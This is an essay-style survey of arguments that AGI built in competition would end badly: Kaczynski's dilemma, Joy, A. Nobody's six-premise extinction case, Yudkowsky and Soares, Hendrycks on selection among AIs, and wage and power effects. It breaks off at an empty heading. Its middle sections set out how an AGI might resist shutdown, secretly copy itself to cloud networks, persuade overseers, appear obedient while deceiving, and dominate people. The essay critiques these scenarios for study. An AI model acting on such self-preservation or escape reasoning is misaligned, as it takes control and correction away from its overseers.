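# Arguments that artificial general intelligence would produce no positive outcome for humanity

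## What the claim says, and what it would take to prove it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they can. OpenAI, Meta and other large firms say they aim to build it. Some writers argue that if firms and states build AGI in competition with one another, the outcome can only be bad: people lose control of it, or a few people control it and the rest lose their income and influence, or people live comfortably but no longer matter. This claim has no standard statement, and many of the people cited for it have argued for something weaker.

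### The terms

AGI is easily confused with narrow AI and superintelligence. Narrow AI handles one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising images, often better than any person, but is of no use for anything else. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that the literature often uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. The distinction matters here because a system that does an accountant's work as well as a good accountant could put accountants out of work, but showing that it could outwit a government requires a further argument.

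Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Whose intentions count is a separate question, since a perfectly aligned system would work as well for a dictator as for a parliament. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems that shape their lives. Disempowerment means that most people lose economic, political or cultural influence, whether to machines or to a few other people. Loss of control would bring disempowerment, but most people could also lose their influence while someone still controlled the AI systems.

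The last term is the baseline, the future without AGI against which one judges an outcome positive or negative. That future would differ from the present. It would have its own wars and discoveries, and people would still fall ill and die. Pessimists bias the comparison in their own favor if they set AGI against a pleasant version of the present, as do optimists if they assume that medicine would stop advancing without AGI.

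### Four readings of "no positive outcome"

The phrase can mean at least four things:

1. *No benefits.* AGI brings no benefits at all.
2. *Net harm.* AGI brings benefits, but the harms outweigh them.
3. *No good ending.* Every end state that AGI could lead to is worse than the baseline.
4. *Bad bet.* Some of the end states are good, but the expected value of building AGI is negative. (Expected value is the sum of each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. Here worth is measured from the baseline, which counts as zero.)

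If the claim means "no benefits", a single real benefit would refute it, such as an AGI curing one patient. Serious pessimists don't defend this reading, and the early texts below readily concede large benefits. People still attack it in debate because a list of likely medical advances is enough to refute it, but that list doesn't refute the other readings.

"Net harm" is a prediction about what will actually happen. Proving or refuting it requires weighing the harms against the benefits, not just listing them. Someone can believe it and still think a good outcome is possible, just as a doctor may expect a patient to die of a curable disease because the patient won't take the medicine.

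The most literal reading of the claim is that AGI has "no good ending". This is very bold, because it covers every future that AGI could bring, and one reachable good end state is enough to refute it. To show that a good future is reachable, an optimist has to describe a series of steps that real firms, governments and voters could take from where they are now. The pessimist has a harder job, which is to rule out every good ending, including those that nobody has yet imagined.

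Neither refutation works against the "bad bet" reading, because a bet can be bad even when a good outcome is possible. Some lottery tickets win, for example, but buying them loses money on average. Refuting this reading requires arguing about how likely each outcome is and how much it is worth, and people disagree about both.

A proof of "no good ending" would also show that AGI has negative expected value, since an average of losses is a loss. The reverse doesn't hold, and public debate often misses this. When a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, many people hear that AGI must end badly, though the estimate leaves a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Such an estimate may be an excellent reason to reject AGI as a bad bet, but it doesn't prove that a good ending is impossible.

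### Kaczynski's dilemma

An early and influential form of the argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He demanded that newspapers publish his manifesto against industrial society, and The Washington Post (1995) printed it that September. A few paragraphs near the end concern intelligent machines.

Kaczynski asks the reader to suppose that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. In his scenario, vast organised systems of machines then do all the work, and people either let the machines make their own decisions or keep control of them.

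If machines made the decisions, Kaczynski says, the human race would be at their mercy, though he declines to guess what they would do. He imagines this happening gradually, rather than through a revolt or a vote to hand over power. As society grows more complicated and machine-made decisions bring better results than human ones, people leave more and more decisions to machines. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are too complex for anybody to make intelligently. People can't switch the machines off by then, because they depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

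If people keep control of the machines, Kaczynski writes, the average person may run a car or a personal computer, but a tiny elite will run the large systems. He thinks this is already so, but that better techniques will tighten the elite's hold and the masses will become superfluous because nobody needs their work. A ruthless elite may exterminate them. A more humane one may use propaganda or other means to lower the birth rate until they die out. Or the elite may consist of "soft-hearted liberals" who act as good shepherds to everyone else, meeting all physical needs, seeing that children grow up in healthy conditions, finding each person a wholesome hobby and "treating" anyone who is dissatisfied. Life would then be so purposeless, he argues, that the shepherds would have to engineer people to stop wanting power over their own lives. The engineered people might be happy, but they would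 not be free and would have sunk to "the status of domestic animals".

Both halves of the argument have gaps. People at the mercy of machines could be harmed, but it doesn't follow that they would be. Kaczynski says that nobody can guess how the machines would behave, so he can't also say that they would behave badly. This half of the dilemma therefore needs either an argument about what such machines would want or the premise that dependence is bad in itself. In the other half, the step from "people keep control" to "a tiny elite keeps control" rests on his view that elites already run all large systems. A reader who thinks that voters have some real control over armies and central banks won't accept that step. His remark about work is stronger. If rulers have had to heed the public partly because they needed its labour, the present checks on them might fail once they no longer need it.

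The good shepherds scenario raises a different problem, because whether its outcome is good depends on one's values. Kaczynski concedes that people would have health, comfort and perhaps happiness, but condemns the outcome because they would lack freedom and purpose. Someone who cares mainly about suffering could consider the same society a great success.

Kaczynski claims less than that AGI can have no good ending. He admits that his scenarios "do not exhaust all the possibilities" and calls them the likeliest kinds of outcome, adding that he can envision no plausible scenario that is any more palatable. His failure to imagine something better is weak evidence that nothing better exists. He also finds the future repellent if computer scientists fail to develop AI, because he foresees a growing surplus of unskilled people and ever more docile workers. He prefers the collapse of industrial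 society to either future: "It would be better to dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences." So even if every step of his argument were sound, he would not have shown that an industrial world with AGI is worse than one without it, which is the comparison at issue here.

### What Joy concluded

The passage reached a far larger public through Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and quoted it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", his article in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He took the dilemma seriously but rejected the passage's writer and his methods. People often conflate the two men, though they wanted different things.

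Joy wrote about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building devices atom by atom), so intelligent machines were one worry among several. According to Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, Joy feared above all that these technologies would let individuals and small groups cause mass destruction, since knowledge alone would be enough to use them. This is almost the opposite of Kaczynski's scenario of a tiny elite. Joy asked for a broad public discussion and for voluntary relinquishment, meaning that humanity would agree to give up certain lines of research. He thought an arms race was perhaps the greatest risk, because "once such a race begins, it's very hard to end it". Dixon notes that Joy offered few other practical measures.

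Joy also saw benefits in the new technologies. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy, the philosopher Max More acknowledged that Joy saw tremendous possibilities in them but judged them too dangerous to handle. More compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous loss is enough to decide what to do. Joy's argument therefore belongs in the "bad bet" category, because he thought extinction was possible, perhaps likely, and asked for caution for that reason.

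More raised two objections that apply to any version of the claim. He argued that giving up the technologies would do harm, because billions of people suffer from diseases that the technologies might cure, and everyone is subject to ageing and death. The worse the future would be without AGI, the more harm AGI could do and still leave humanity better off. He also rejected the sharp division between people and machines, and preferred Kurzweil's forecast that people would gradually take the new technology into their own bodies and minds. If that is possible, control by people and control by machines are not the only possible outcomes. The resulting beings might not count as humanity, however. Kaczynski expected engineering to transform people beyond recognition, and listed that transformation among the horrors.

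### Three branches, and a condition

Kaczynski treats comfort for all as something that an elite grants. It could also come about through, for example, public ownership or laws that the majority can enforce. A complete pessimistic argument therefore has to rule out a positive outcome in three cases.

- *AGI that nobody controls.* The pessimist must show that people would lose the power to correct or stop the systems, and that what followed would be worse than the baseline.
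- *AGI that a few control.* Here the machines do as they are told, so success at alignment is no answer. The pessimist must show that the few would neither share the gains nor be made to.
- *Widely shared plenty.* Nobody starves and nobody rules alone. The pessimist must show that a life in which nobody's effort is needed is worse than the life people would otherwise have had, or that the plenty would not last.

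Joy's fear of small groups with terrible weapons fits best under the last heading, because sharing the products of AGI is much safer than sharing AGI itself. A society that shared both might not stay comfortable for long. The branches can also occur in sequence, as when a small group takes control and later loses it.

To prove "no good ending", the pessimist must rule out a good ending on all three branches. "Bad bet" is easier to prove, because the pessimist only has to show that the good endings are unlikely enough or the bad ones bad enough. The branches also need different kinds of evidence. Whether people can keep control is partly a question for engineers, and who receives the gains is a question for economists and political scientists. Whether comfort without purpose is a bad life is a question about values that no experiment can settle alone.

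The claim also carries a condition. It concerns AGI built under commercial pressure, the push on a firm to release sooner or spend less on safety because rivals, investors or customers reward it. A race is a contest in which each developer gains by being first, so that caution by one may hand the lead to another. The claim may hold of AGI that comes out of such a contest and fail of AGI that a slower public project produced. By the same token, an optimist who describes how a patient international laboratory could do it safely hasn't answered a claim about firms in a hurry, unless the hurry can be stopped. (Keeping many of the benefits without building AGI at all is a separate proposal again.)

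Whether removing commercial pressure would remove the harm also depends on the branch of the argument. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane give four reasons why development continued after more than 33,000 people signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023: what is technically possible tends to get done, science advances, the market promises profit, and each competitor believes that a less scrupulous one would carry on. Only the last two involve competition or profit. They apply the last to states as well, since they expect China to continue if the United States slows down. A rushed developer might lose control of a system that a careful one would have controlled. But if plenty without purpose is bad, it is bad whoever built the machines and has little to do with commerce.

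### Where development stands in December 2026

Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported that OpenAI said in September that the model meaningfully approximates AGI. Later that month OpenAI held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not keep well enough to what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems, resumed after cutting off the models' internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before its rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records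 that Anthropic and Google released flagship models within the same ten days, and Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from those three firms and Meta since January. Ability and obedience have not advanced together. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the new Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In early December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could raise only once reliable means of control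 existed. According to Nakanune.ru's *OpenAI призвала ограничить развитие "сверхразумного" ИИ* (2026), they warned that even an AI loyal to humanity could slip out of control.

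## The case that AGI built in competition ends in loss of control

Kaczynski declined to guess how machines would behave once people depended on them. Later pessimists do guess, and they also explain why firms and states would build machines they couldn't control. The boldest version of this argument is *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, a 2025 essay by the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody. He later turned it into a book, *Driven to Extinction*, whose first chapter, *The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction*, softens several of the claims. He thinks competition makes disaster inevitable, which goes further than the many researchers who think it makes disaster more likely.

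### The argument in six premises

1. *Competition rewards risk.* A firm or government that slows down for safety loses ground to one that doesn't.
2. *Safety costs performance.* Safeguards make a system less useful, so reckless developers beat careful ones.
3. *Nobody can enforce a ban.* Governments would build AGI in secret, companies would find loopholes, and small groups would eventually build it in a basement.
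4. *AGI will protect itself.* A system with a long-term goal can't reach the goal if someone switches it off, so it will try to prevent this.
5. *AGI will escape oversight.* It will copy itself elsewhere, or win over the people in charge, before it reveals what it can do.
6. *AGI will remove or dominate people.* An indifferent system would do so because people are in its way, and a benevolent one would do so in self-defence.

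Most of the six are tendencies, but A. Nobody states them as laws. If all six held without exception, nobody could prevent the loss of control.

He wrote the essay with ChatGPT's help and quoted its claim that it would have found any serious flaw in his reasoning. That claim does not strengthen his case, because chatbots tend to agree with their users. To his credit, he ended by asking readers to look for flaws in the logic.

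### Racing and bans

According to A. Nobody, chief executives who all agreed that AGI was dangerous would still build it because the market would force them to, and heads of government would build it in secret for fear of one another. Whether this is right depends on how dangerous they think AGI is. Two governments that were both sure AGI would kill everyone, whoever built it, would have no reason to race. If one stopped, the other would only destroy itself by continuing, and if one continued, the other would gain nothing by joining in, since everyone would die anyway.

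Competitors can rationally accept a small risk of losing control of their AI to avoid defeat. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines commanders who see a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give them more autonomy, but are certain to lose the war if they hold back while the enemy doesn't. If the extra autonomy would win them the war as long as they kept control, they will take the gamble when they consider defeat more than a tenth as bad as losing control, as many wartime leaders would.

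The first and last premises are therefore in tension. The more firmly competitors believe that AGI will turn on its makers, the less they expect to gain by building it first. Both premises can be true only while competitors doubt the danger, as many of them do. In that case, the race is driven partly by a mistaken belief, which people can correct. Firms can also pause, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

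The premise that safety reduces performance conflates two kinds of safety. Customers want a system that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so a developer that works on these things has a better product. Protection against a rare catastrophe benefits the whole world, but the developer pays the whole cost, and customers have little reason to pay extra for it. Competing firms will therefore tend to spend too little on it unless the law makes them. That is a serious problem, but it does not establish A. Nobody's claim that ethical developers always lose.

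He argues against a ban on the grounds that states would cheat, since each would assume the others were cheating. He also argues that AGI is "purely computational", so anyone with enough computing power could build it in secret, whereas nuclear weapons need special materials and large plants.

At present the most advanced AI needs large plants too. The biggest AI data centres draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as 20,000 American houses each drawing the 48-kilowatt maximum of a 200-amp supply. Inspectors could find a site of that size from its power lines and trace its chips to a handful of manufacturers. This also weakens the first part of the case, because a state that can check on its rivals doesn't have to assume that they are cheating.

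Development is now extremely resource-intensive, as the later chapter grants, but the chapter predicts that this will change. That prediction could be right, since a human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, which shows that general intelligence doesn't physically require a giant data centre. A finished AGI would also take far less computing power to run than to develop, so someone could run a stolen or freely downloadable AGI in a basement long before anyone could build one there. But a ban would be impossible only if computing became cheap enough before governments agreed on any effective controls, and if governments then failed to tighten controls as costs fell. Even a ban that lasted only 30 years would give researchers that much more time to work on alignment.

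### Self-preservation and escape

In A. Nobody's main argument for self-preservation, an AGI protects itself so that it can finish its task, and it need not fear death. He imagines an AGI with the task of solving climate change over 100 years. If the AGI concludes that people might switch it off before it has finished, preventing this becomes part of the task. Survival is a means to the goal, as money is to most human goals.

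The reasoning is sound for some goals but not others. A system whose only aim is to finish today's accounts gains nothing by surviving until tomorrow, and the chapter concedes that an AGI without any particular task would have no reason to preserve itself. Even the climate system only needs the work to continue, so it could accept being switched off if an equally capable successor took over. Developers might also give a system a stronger aim of accepting correction, a property that researchers call corrigibility. A. Nobody answers that a sufficiently intelligent system might reinterpret or override such an aim. That is possible, but he doesn't show that it would happen.

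He adds that a system could also come to preserve itself by accident or by design. Developers might tell it to defend itself against cyberattacks, and it might treat an attempt to switch it off as an attack. This is plausible because people often write careless instructions. He also thinks armies will want weapons that nobody can disable, and firms will want trading systems that never stop. But here he confuses an enemy's ability to switch a system off with the owner's. An army wants a drone that the enemy can't disable but its own commander can recall, and a hedge fund wants to be able to stop a trading program that is losing money.

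The original essay also holds that an AGI will rewrite or abandon any goal that makes it less efficient. This undercuts the argument for self-preservation. A system can only be efficient relative to some goal, and a system whose goal is to solve climate change has every reason to keep that goal. The chapter fixes this problem by describing a system that keeps its goal but interprets it in a way its makers never intended, perhaps because their instructions were vague or contradictory.

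A. Nobody moves from self-preservation to escape, suggesting that an AGI in a closely watched laboratory would first secretly copy parts of itself onto cloud networks or persuade its overseers to give it more freedom. But an AGI that wants to escape may not be able to. Most prisoners want to leave, and many are as clever as their guards, yet few get out. He answers the objection that an AGI might need too much computing power to leave its data centre by saying that what people consider impossible is only a puzzle to a superintelligence. This answer switches from AGI to superintelligence partway through the argument. It could also be used to dismiss any safeguard, including one that would work. Still, developers have reason to worry about escape, and OpenAI cut its models off from the internet before it resumed training them in 2026.

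Building many AGI systems makes it more likely that at least one escapes human control. If each of 300 systems independently had a 1% chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be about 95%. That doesn't make a takeover likely, because an escaped system would share the world with the others, some of which might help people contain it. If the 300 were copies of the same model, they would be more likely to all stay contained or all escape, and an escape would then be much worse.

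A. Nobody overstates the importance of the fifth premise, because people could also lose control without any escape. The ending he considers most realistic is a slow one, in which people rely on AGI for more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. Hendrycks describes how this might happen inside a company. At first, staff check everything an AI system produces. After months without an error, they stop checking to save money. Then they give the system vaguer tasks, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. No single step is reckless, and any firm that refused to take these steps would fall behind its rivals. Hendrycks's account adds an economic motive to the drift into dependence that Kaczynski describes.

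### Why would a benevolent AGI turn on people?

A. Nobody argues that even a perfectly benevolent AGI would have to destroy or enslave humanity. Even if it told the truth, sought no power and existed only to serve people, he says, they would fear it and their governments would prepare to destroy it. It can't help anyone unless it exists, so it would have to strike first, either by wiping people out or by controlling them so completely that they could never threaten it. He admits that the AGI's only truly benevolent act would be to let itself die, but insists that a superintelligence wouldn't do this.

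He mistakenly ends up treating the AGI's survival as more important than helping people, though it first mattered only because the AGI has to exist in order to help them. A doctor has to stay alive to treat her patients, but that gives her no reason to kill them to save herself. If the AGI really cares only about human welfare, exterminating people defeats the only purpose of its survival.

Suppose human welfare is scored from 0 to 100, with extinction at 0. People would score 100 with such an AGI's help, 40 if they switched it off, and 60 as its safe and comfortable captives. Even if the AGI were certain that people would switch it off, leaving them alone would yield 40 and killing them would yield 0, so it would never choose to exterminate them.

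Captivity is harder to dismiss. With these numbers, domination scores higher than leaving people free once the chance of a shutdown rises above two-thirds. Competition could lower that threshold to 40%, because a shutdown would score near 0 if the AGI expected a careless rival to build a lethal system afterward. But this result depends on scoring captivity at 60. An AGI that put a high value on human freedom might score it at 20, and in the original case it would then let people switch it off. The danger is a system that looks after people's health and comfort but gives their freedom little weight. Developers could build one by mistake, and it would closely resemble Kaczynski's good shepherds. It would also be an alignment failure, whereas A. Nobody set out to show that successful alignment wouldn't help.

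The later chapter concedes that only some people might want to destroy the AGI, and that it might need to eliminate only some of them, which would benefit the rest. This version is at least coherent, since an AGI that simply added up welfare might kill a thousand people to save a billion. But it still requires the AGI to have no rule against killing and to find no gentler way to stay safe, such as keeping backups or earning trust. The chapter also concedes that a benevolent AGI might find a way to survive without coercion, but asks whether the reader would bet all of humanity on it. That argues only that building AGI is a bad bet, when the argument was supposed to prove that no good ending is possible.

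### Yudkowsky and Soares

An indifferent AGI is a more serious worry than a benevolent one, but A. Nobody says little about why an AGI would turn out indifferent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make that argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding.

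Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, under present methods, developers grow an AI system rather than design it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, without knowing what most of the numbers do. The system may then behave well in training but pursue something else in unfamiliar situations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People later invented sweeteners that have the taste without the energy. Similarly, a superintelligence might pursue things that nobody chose and that have little to do with human welfare. It would use the Earth's matter and energy for its own ends, and people would lose any fight over them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how the fight would go, but they compare people's position to that of a beginner playing a top chess program, who can't predict its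 moves but can predict that it will win.

Their case doesn't depend on capitalism, because a single builder would be enough to cause a loss of control. Competition only helps to explain why somebody would take the risk. They want an international ban, so they don't accept that nobody can enforce one. They take seriously the problem of someone building AGI in a basement, and suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

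The most doubtful step in the argument is from goals that differ from the intended ones to goals that leave no room for people. Human goals don't exactly match what evolution selected for, but they overlap with it, since most parents still love their children. Training might likewise produce a system with some odd goals and some real concern for people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that free and happy people are very unlikely to be the best means to whatever goals a superintelligence ends up with. That is persuasive if those goals could be almost anything, but less so if training tends to produce goals close to the intended ones, which is a question for experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares add that experiments on weaker systems may not settle it, because a superintelligence could defeat its makers the first time their methods fail, leaving them no chance to try again.

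The claim depends on its condition about methods. If researchers learned to read a system's aims from its inner workings and to correct them, the conclusion would no longer follow. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this breakthrough in time, so they want everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence. Their argument rules out a good outcome for one kind of superintelligence, but leaves open whether people could build a safe kind later.

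### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks reaches a similar conclusion in the paper that introduced the now widespread argument about natural selection among AIs. The argument doesn't assume that an AI is superintelligent or plans to escape. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection operates wherever individuals vary, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build each version on the last, and customers drop the less successful ones.

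He expects the process to favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. Suppose some firms tell their AI agents never to break the law and others tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. The second group of agents has more options and will sometimes make more money, so more firms will copy it. If the two groups started out equal in number and firms copied the second only 10% more often in each round, it would outnumber the first by about ten to one after 24 rounds. The same reasoning applies to self-preservation. Of two equally useful systems, one that a company can easily switch off is more likely to disappear than one that has become part of its daily operations, even if neither has a long-term goal.

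Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It can be written as

w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

where z is the amount of the trait that a system has, say its willingness to deceive, and w is the number of copies it leaves. On the left is the change in the average amount of the trait, multiplied by the average number of copies. The first term on the right is positive if deceitful systems get more copies than honest ones. The second term covers changes that occur during copying, as when a developer trains some of the deceit out of the next version.

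Customers, courts and regulators influence which AI systems spread, and developers decide what to change in each new one. Farmers have used similar control to breed gentler cattle for thousands of years. Natural selection favours whatever traits get copied, rather than selfishness as such, and those traits could include obedience as long as people do the choosing.

Hendrycks has two good answers. First, people can only select for what they can see, so they may end up favouring systems that merely appear obedient. Volkswagen's cars, for example, passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests and reduced emissions until they were over. Second, competition may push people to let AI systems do the selecting, and those systems could then produce new generations too quickly for anyone to check.

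Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is a weaker point, because it is broad enough to cover both an AI system that takes over a person's job and one that fights to stay switched on. Evidence that AI systems will replace workers isn't evidence that they will resist being shut down. But Hendrycks concludes only that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and he says worldwide coordination could thwart it. He also proposes several defences, including better training objectives, a built-in check that blocks immoral actions, and institutions that restrain selfish systems. He thinks none is reliable alone, but several together might be.

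### Could people and machines live together?

Critics of the extinction argument often reply that very unequal parties can live together for a long time. When both benefit, the relationship is called mutualism. Gut bacteria, for example, get food and shelter from people and help them get more nourishment from their meals. Neither side has to trust or understand the other. A commenter on one of A. Nobody's later essays proposed that people build this kind of dependence on purpose, so that the failure of either side would endanger the other.

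Hendrycks had already given the pessimist's answer, which is that returning favours makes sense only while the other party has something to offer. AI systems that surpassed people at everything would gain little from working with them and would do better to cooperate with each other. He compares human members of a group of advanced AIs to toddlers on a jury, and notes that people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. A. Nobody replied to the commenter that a superintelligence would see trust as a liability. It might make people safe to keep by monitoring them so closely that they could never betray it, but he doubted whether such people would be any better than domesticated.

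The raven example doesn't prove as much as Hendrycks needs. People don't cooperate with ravens, but ravens are still plentiful because exterminating them would be a lot of trouble for little gain. Other species have fared worse when people wanted their land. Mutualism refutes the claim that a stronger party must destroy a weaker one, but it doesn't show that people would stay useful. Competition makes that less likely, because a firm that still depends on human workers has a reason to replace them if machines are cheaper.

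In the essay that prompted this exchange, A. Nobody himself allows one way for some people to survive. An AGI might keep them as caretakers who could improvise repairs if a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse knocked out its machines. It would keep as few of them as possible, make them comfortable, restrict their births and raise them to imagine no other way of life. He likens the result to a Garden of Eden without the forbidden fruit. He doesn't think this likely, because the AGI could probably design better backups and might not tolerate even a small risk of revolt. People raised never to question anything may also be poor at improvising in an emergency, a problem he partly recognizes. He calls the essay highly speculative and says he doesn't really accept its premise.

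Even so, admitting this possibility means giving up his claim that extinction is inevitable, though he can still argue that people will lose control, since the caretakers would have none. Few people would call it a positive outcome if a handful of survivors lived as caretakers, even well-fed ones.

### Is intelligence itself the problem?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, blames general intelligence itself, while the arguments above all blame the machines' goals or the people who build them. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. Klotz argues that the abilities that produce cures and power stations also produce these threats, so even a well-aligned AGI would bring new dangers along with its benefits.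 Those dangers might also arrive faster than anyone could learn to deal with them.

The comparison is lopsided because horseshoe crabs are a whole group of related species, most of them long extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single young species. Mammals as a group have lasted some 200 million years. Klotz has only one generally intelligent species to go on, and it hasn't died out. He acknowledges that his evidence is only suggestive, and he asks for caution rather than an end to AI research.

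If human intelligence is already dangerous, as Klotz argues, the future without AGI is dangerous too, and AGI could reduce some of those dangers while adding others. Klotz considers this the best objection to his view. He replies that intelligence has so far created threats to survival faster than ways to prevent them. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether a world with AGI would be more dangerous than one without it.

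### Inevitable or likely?

Three of the six premises describe real tendencies. Competition often rewards risk, firms underspend on protection against rare disasters, and many long-term goals give a system some reason to avoid being switched off. Together with Hendrycks's account of gradual delegation, these tendencies make a loss of control likely enough to take seriously. It still isn't inevitable, because each tendency has exceptions that people could make more common through law, treaties or better design.

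The claim that loss of control is "inevitable" must rest on the other three premises: that no one can ever enforce a ban, that an AGI will succeed in escaping, and that it will then remove or dominate people. These are the premises A. Nobody supports least well. The size of today's data centres counts against the first, he treats AGI as already superintelligent in the second, and his argument about benevolent AGI fails to establish the third. Yudkowsky and Soares give a much better reason to fear what a superintelligence would do, but their argument depends on it being built with present methods and on people failing to stop its development.

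The six premises are also less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each had a 90% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, the chance that all six were true would be only 53%. The real chances aren't independent, and people could lose control by gradual delegation even if no system escaped, so the true chance of losing control could be higher or lower. But even a much lower chance could make AGI not worth the risk, just as few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing.

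## The case that AGI under full control would still harm most people

Suppose every AGI does exactly what its owner wants. This is the half of Kaczynski's dilemma in which people keep control, and he more or less assumed that a tiny elite would hold it. Later writers try to explain how that would happen and why the elite would neglect everyone else. They argue that an early lead in AGI could grow into lasting power, that governments and firms would stop investing in people they no longer needed, and that people could lose their influence through small, lawful steps that nobody planned.

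### How a head start could last

*The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad*, an essay on an online forum about AI risk, begins with who would have AGI first, which is most likely a for-profit company. When the essay appeared, OpenAI capped its investors' returns at 100 times their investment, but it hadn't specified who would get any profits above the cap.

In the essay's next scenario, the profit motive is no obstacle and a developer releases AGI to the public in stages. Some people would get the best systems before others, and would probably use them to become more intelligent and stop ageing. Greater intelligence would help them acquire more resources, above all computing power, which would make them even more intelligent. At best, one of them would become a benevolent dictator. According to the essay, it is more likely that several would fight over resources, and that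 the winner would be whoever was most willing to do anything to win.

The advantage from a head start depends on how fast each group grows. If two groups both double their resources every year and one starts a year earlier, it will always have twice as much as the other, which is far from enough to dominate the world. If both double every month, the same one-year lead amounts to 12 doublings, or about 4,000 times as much. The gap also widens over time if the leaders grow faster than the rest, as the essay expects. If two groups start out equal and one grows by 100% a year while the other grows by 50%, the first will have about 18 times as much after ten years.

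AGI could also make it harder for newcomers to catch up. At present a small firm can beat a rich one because talented people are scarce, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for the highest bidder. A firm with AGI could make as many copies of its best machine researcher as its computers could run, so money would buy results more reliably. Newcomers could still compete if they could rent the same AGI, as they can rent today's models. The argument therefore holds only if the leaders keep their best systems to themselves, or have so much more computing power that renting the same AGI would barely help newcomers.

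Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how such a lead could turn into political power. In his scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI firms from the ordinary rules. The firms absorb much of the rest of the economy, including energy and logistics, and the state draws them into its security apparatus because their systems have military uses. Eventually the firms can punish a country or a competitor by cutting off its access to AI, much like a national strike. Carvalho calls the scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with terrible consequences, and this part of it depends on rivals being unable to catch up cheaply.

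If the leaders have exclusive access and outgrow everyone else, and no government can stop them, a few people will end up with power that nobody can challenge. This doesn't yet show that most people would be worse off, because those few might share what they have.

### What caps a wage

Most people live on what they or their relatives earn, so AGI's effect on wages matters a great deal. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour, and a machine can do an hour of her work equally well for $20. No employer who can use the machine will pay her more than $20. If the machine's price falls to $2 and then to $0.20, the most she can earn from bookkeeping in a 2,000-hour working year falls from $40,000 to $4,000 and then to $400.

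A worker can avoid the limit that machines put on her pay by moving to a task they can't do, but other displaced workers will do the same and push down pay there. Once AGI and capable robots could do every task, the only jobs left for her would be those where customers insist on a person.

Economists often reply that people would keep some paid work even if machines were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook 10 meals. If the person cooks 10 meals, the machine has half an hour free to write 50 reports, so its owner gains by paying her something to cook. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses this using a common metaphor, in which people are to AGI as ants are to people. Even with a gap that large, people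 might be worth trading with, since an AGI's time always has other uses.

This reply explains why the cook would have a job, but not whether she could live on her pay. The owner won't pay her more for an hour's work than the price of the half-hour of machine time it saves. If a machine-hour costs $0.40, she earns at most $0.20 an hour, the same ceiling the bookkeeper faced. Comparative advantage guarantees a positive wage, but that wage can be far below the cost of living. Carvalho adds that people may lose some of their comparative advantage, because they will put less effort into learning skills when machines outcompete them.

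Whether anyone could live on $0.20 an hour depends on prices. If machines also made everything 100 times cheaper, $0.20 would buy what $20 buys now. Films and legal advice might become that cheap. But food and housing need land and energy, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI systems could outbid people for both, even while the economy grew. A landowner who can rent a field to a data-centre company for $50,000 a year won't rent it to a farmer for $500. People might then be unable to afford food, even if entertainment cost almost nothing.

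### What the economic models assume

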